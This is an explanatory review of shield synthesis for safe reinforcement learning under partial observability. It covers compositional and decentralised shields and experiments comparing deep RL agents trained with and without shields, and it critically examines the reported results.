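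Sheng and colleagues allowed one hour for computing each region. Without splitting, the 2021 algorithm failed to finish in three of nine worlds, the smallest of which had 1,081 states. With splitting, it finished in all nine, including a version of Rocks with 1.2 million states. No shielded agent entered an unsafe state in ten runs per world, while unshielded agents did so between 0.5 and 192 times on average. However, the planner tracks only a sample of the states it may be in, so it could overlook a dangerous one. They acknowledge that safety depends on a large enough sample for the variant that removes unsafe actions before each round of planning.

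The method needs a world that divides naturally into parts, and someone who knows how to divide it. The combined region is always a productive winning region, but it can be smaller than the winning region for the whole model. In one example, a robot is just inside a room with obstacles ahead, and its only safe way out is to step back into the previous room and try again until it slips and moves two cells forward instead of one. Each room's solution depends on the other's, as in the example with rooms A and B, so the computation finds neither solution.

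Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, used a similar idea for deep RL. They divided Obstacle and Refuel into quadrants by hand. Evade and Intercept have a second moving agent, so they used 16 parts, one for each combination of the two agents' quadrants. If the agent may be in either of two parts, it can take only actions that both parts' shields allow. Carr and Topcu also co-wrote the 2023 paper with Jansen, and the 2025 paper acknowledges early input from Junges and Jansen.

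Splitting reduced the computing time for Obstacle(16), which has 257 states, from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. Obstacle(20), which has 401 states, took 1,605 seconds with splitting and did not finish within 100,000 seconds (nearly 28 hours) without it. So even a few hundred states can be too many for the 2021 algorithm if the agent can't tell most of them apart.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu report that their shields work in environments two orders of magnitude larger than other methods can handle. The state counts they list show a much smaller gain. In each family of environments, the largest one with a split shield and a full state count has 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest one with an undivided shield. The number of belief supports may have grown far more, but they do not list it.

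Their theorem shows only that the combined shield avoids bad states, not that it always leaves the agent an action. If the only safe move is left in one quadrant and right in another, and the agent may be in either, the two shields together allow no move. In their training runs, agents had no safety violations with split or undivided shields, compared with an average of 3,153 without a shield. But during training, 75 percent of runs with split shields succeeded, compared with 90 percent with undivided ones. After training, both reached 95 percent.

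When several agents act at once and cannot communicate, whether one agent's move is safe depends on what the others do. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, start from a hand-written description of which joint situations are safe and in what order they may occur. Their program turns this description into one shield for the whole group and then derives a separate shield for each agent. Each agent's shield tracks the joint situations that fit what that agent has observed, and allows moves that are safe in combination with any moves the other shields allow.

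Yang and Yoshida tested this with two or three agents on tiny grids. When agents picked their moves at random, they collided in 73 to 99 percent of runs without shields and never with them. Under one cautious description, the agents mostly stayed where they were, and all of them reached their targets in at most 5.5 percent of runs. A more permissive description let them move more freely, but in some settings a shield often found no move it could guarantee was safe. With three agents on a four-by-four grid, this happened in 41 percent of runs when they could see one cell in each direction. When they could see two cells, the rate fell to 2 percent, and the share of runs in which all three reached their targets rose from 26 to 53 percent.

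## Deep learning agents trained with and without a shield

A shield keeps an agent safe even if the agent learns nothing useful. Carr and colleagues tested how shields affect learning by training deep RL agents, whose policies are neural networks, in one version of each of the six grid worlds from the previous section.

### Six worlds and five algorithms

The worlds had between 37 and 5,976 states. Their rewards were sparse, so an agent learned little until it first reached its goal. In Refuel and Evade, it earned 10 points for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. In Avoid, Intercept and Obstacle, it earned 1,000 points for success, lost 1,000 for failure, and lost one point per step. Most episodes ended within 100 steps.

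Carr and colleagues trained agents with five algorithms. REINFORCE, the simplest, runs a whole episode and then makes the actions in it more likely if the total reward was high. PPO is similar but limits how much each update can change the policy. DQN learns to predict the total future reward of each action, called its Q-value, and mostly picks the action with the highest Q-value. DDQN is a variant that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate these values. Discrete SAC learns both a policy and Q-values, and in these experiments it also had a memory layer for past observations. REINFORCE trained for 5,000 episodes and the others for 100,000 steps.

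Carr and colleagues trained agents with and without a shield. In both cases, the network received either the plain observation or the belief support from a state estimator. The shields were computed beforehand and served as action masks, which remove the forbidden actions before the agent picks one.

Jansen and his coauthors had to write their own software to connect the shields to a standard RL library. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that RL researchers still seldom use shields, partly because of such obstacles. Their tool, TempestPy, computes a shield and passes it to common RL software as an action mask. But it matches each observation to a single state of the model, so it is built for agents that can see the state.

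### Violations before and after removing the shield

The table gives the safety violations of REINFORCE agents, averaged over the six worlds. The agents in the last two rows trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes, after which Carr and colleagues removed it all at once or gradually.

| Setting | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
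| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues label these figures as violations per episode, but they also note that an episode can contain at most one violation, so the figures must be totals over the 5,000 episodes. If so, unshielded agents violated the specification in 63 percent of episodes during training. After training, they violated it in 20 percent, if the second column also covers 5,000 episodes. Shielded agents had no violations, as expected from the theorems, so this result mainly confirms that the software works.

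Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu list the same two figures for unshielded agents in their 2025 paper on split shields, although they used four kinds of world instead of six. They probably reused the figures, in which case the match does not confirm the earlier result. They also report that unshielded agents succeeded in 25 percent of runs during training and 40 percent afterwards, far less often than shielded agents.

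In the 2023 paper's experiments, agents still violated the specification after their shield was removed. This contradicts the abstract, where Carr and colleagues write that agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting", so that users can eventually disable a shield that is too strict. After sudden removal, agents violated the specification in 1,867 of the remaining 4,000 training episodes, or 47 percent. Once training was over, they still had about half as many violations as agents that had never had a shield. Gradual removal worked much better, but Carr and colleagues concede in the main text that it cannot prevent violations completely.

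Removing the shield suddenly is risky because it has kept the agent from experiencing the consequences of unsafe actions. An agent that could never drive into a trap has had no chance to learn that traps are bad. With gradual removal, the shield is active with a probability p that falls from 1 to 0, so the agent experiences some of these consequences while it is still partially protected.

It is unclear how gradually this happened. Carr and colleagues write that they reduced p "by learning rate α". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of the same work, lists the learning rate as 0.03, but not how often p fell by that amount. If p fell every episode, the shield was gone after 34 episodes, and the agents then had only 27 violations in almost 4,000 unshielded episodes. It is hard to see why a 34-episode transition would make such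 a difference. If p fell only at each evaluation, every 100 episodes, the shield stayed partly active until about episode 4,400 and could have prevented many violations.

The preprint describes another way to fade out a shield. The agent receives a penalty for each action that the shield would have forbidden, and the penalty shrinks over time. This would teach the agent directly what the shield forbids. The published paper describes only the method with the falling probability.

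*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests a related idea in a two-player version of the game Snake, with the state fully visible. Some of its shields subtract 100 points for each action they block, so the agent learns about unsafe actions without taking them. Agents with one of these shields earned slightly more reward in training than agents with a plain shield. But that shield tolerated a risk of 50 percent, compared with 1 percent for the plain one, so the penalties may not explain the gain.

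### How a shield changes exploration

Carr and colleagues illustrate how a shield affects learning with a choice between three regions. Region A is harmless but has no way to the goal, region B always leads to the goal, and region C carries a small chance of disaster. An agent that chooses at random enters B in only a third of its episodes. If C offers a shorter way to a reward, it may look like the best choice until the first disaster. A reach-avoid shield blocks A and C, so the agent enters B from the first episode.

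In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random without a shield crashes after about 12 steps on average, and 95 percent of its episodes end with a large loss. With a shield, it cannot crash and reaches the exit after about 47 steps on average, so it collects the reward many times before it has learned anything. In Evade, the shield raises the success rate of random moves only from about 1 percent to 8 percent, so the agent still needs many episodes to earn its first points.

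Unshielded agents can also settle on a policy that is safe but useless. In Avoid, they learned to stay in a corner that the patrols cannot reach, which earns −100 points on average, while the best policy earns 991. With a shield, an agent no longer risks losing 1,000 points each time it tries to leave the corner, though the shield does not force it to leave.

Adding a shield after training may not make up for training without one. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compares two simple Snake agents, both with a shield switched on, over 100 games each. The agent that had also trained with a shield won 96 games, and the one that had trained without a shield won 54.

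It is less clear how much faster shielded agents learn. In the abstract of the 2022 preprint, Carr and colleagues claimed that shielded agents need an order of magnitude fewer training episodes. In the published abstract, they claimed only that a shield can improve the speed of learning and the final performance. The weaker claim fits the results better, since the benefit was large in Obstacle and marginal in Evade.

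### Blocking actions or supplying information

A shield may help partly because it tracks the belief support, which is useful in itself. The state estimator supplies this information without blocking any actions. Suppose a robot sees an orange or a blue light at the start, and much later must choose between two doors according to the colour. A robot without memory can't tell which door to choose from its current observation, but its belief support still depends on the colour it saw.

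The estimator sped up learning in Avoid and Obstacle. In Obstacle, a shielded REINFORCE agent with plain observations needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn the task, while one with the belief support learned it quickly. But overall, Carr and colleagues found that the shield helped more than the estimator and significantly improved even agents that already had the estimator.

One reason is that an agent can have access to its belief support and still take risks. In one Obstacle episode, an unshielded DQN agent could have been in either of two columns. Going south was a good move in one column but led towards a trap in the other. The network's Q-values were 784 for south, 733 for west, 687 for east and 606 for north. The agent went south twice and hit the trap, losing 1,000 points. When the belief support contained only positions in the dangerous column, the Q-value for south was −456. The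 network had learned to give south a low value there, but when the agent's column was uncertain, the possible gain outweighed the danger. The shield blocks such moves.

Carr and colleagues also gave an unshielded agent in Obstacle the observation, the belief support and the list of allowed actions, which is all the information a shielded agent could use. A shielded agent given only the observation still performed far better. The unshielded agent could have learned to choose only allowed actions, but it had to do so by trial and error.

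This is good evidence that blocking itself matters, although it comes from one world and a small network. The shielded agent also had more information than its observations alone provided. In Obstacle, all cells except the traps and the exit look the same, and the REINFORCE network has no memory, so without a shield it would have to choose between the four directions with the same probabilities everywhere. The mask changes with the belief support, so the shielded agent can behave differently in different parts of the maze.

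In one test, REINFORCE agents could see the full state, and they quickly learned the best policy in all six worlds, even without a shield. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the hidden state. In another test, agents received extra rewards during training, in most worlds for getting closer to the goal. They learned faster in the first 1,000 episodes, but these rewards could harm their final performance and seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks. In both tests, shielded agents earned more on average than unshielded ones.

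### Where shields helped little or did harm

In Evade, the shield raised the success rate of random moves but barely improved that of trained agents. The shield often blocks nothing, and when it does block a move, the agent usually has another that is just as good. In one situation the shield blocks south, and the agent goes east instead. In another it blocks both south and east, and the agent scans the grid, which also reduces its uncertainty. Many of the blocked moves have only a tiny chance of ending in a collision, so an unshielded agent can usually make them safely and earn about the same reward.

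In Refuel, a shield can make results worse if episodes are very short. Unshielded rovers often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery and relying on lucky movements. A shielded rover has to turn back and recharge while it still can, so it may need several attempts to get through. In short episodes, it never reached the goal. This disadvantage disappeared as Carr and colleagues allowed longer episodes. It is a practical consequence of the theorem on reaching the goal, which sets no limit on the number of steps.

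DQN and DDQN also struggled to find the best policy in Intercept, even with a shield, though the shield improved the results of all five algorithms. Carr and colleagues suggest that DQN and DDQN had too little data to make use of the belief supports. The settings listed in the preprint point to other possible causes. The learning rate of 0.03 is thirty times the usual starting value for Adam, the training method used, and no activation function is listed for the DQN and DDQN networks. If their hidden layer had none, these networks could compute only weighted sums of their inputs, which would be a severe handicap.

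Shields that allow no risk can also reduce reward when the agent sees the full state, as in the second drone test by Könighofer and colleagues. The wind in each cell had a 5 percent chance of pushing the drone off course. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, where the risk of hitting a building was fairly high. Shields with a risk limit of 3 or 5 percent made it keep slightly further from the buildings but still let it fly between them. These shields ruled out the most dangerous routes and kept most of the useful ones, which is probably why agents trained with them earned the most reward. But the drone violated safety more often in training than it did under the zero-risk shield.

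According to Könighofer and colleagues, a strict shield can also slow down learning because it prevents an agent from visiting unsafe states, and such visits can help the agent generalize and understand its task.

### How much weight the results can bear

Each point on the learning curves of Carr and colleagues is an average over only ten evaluation episodes. When success is worth 1,000 points and failure −1,000, one more crash in place of a success lowers that average by about 200. They smoothed the curves over five evaluations, which reduces this noise. But they don't mention averaging over repeated training runs, and in RL two runs with identical settings can produce very different results. Könighofer and colleagues, by contrast, averaged the results of five runs in their first drone test.

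Carr and colleagues mostly used the default settings from the RL library's examples and kept them the same with and without a shield. The comparison is fair in that respect, but better settings might have narrowed the gap. They varied the network size and learning rate only for REINFORCE in Refuel and Obstacle, and left fuller tuning to others.

The worlds are also small and simulated, and each shield came from the same model as the simulator, so its list of possible transitions was exactly right. The experiment therefore does not test how much safety or reward an agent loses when the list contains mistakes, which is likely to matter more on a real robot.

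Carr and colleagues did not compare shields with cost-constrained RL, which penalises safety costs above a set limit. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) includes such a comparison for a different kind of shield, which samples 20 possible futures at each step. Averaged over five training runs, the shielded agents had far fewer violations during training than agents using CPO, a well-known cost-constrained method, even though the CPO agents trained two to five times as long. In one of the paper's environments, training began with the shield off, and the shield was fully active only after 30 episodes. Unlike the POMDP shields, this shield does not guarantee safety in advance. Nobody has yet run the same comparison in the six worlds of the 2023 paper.
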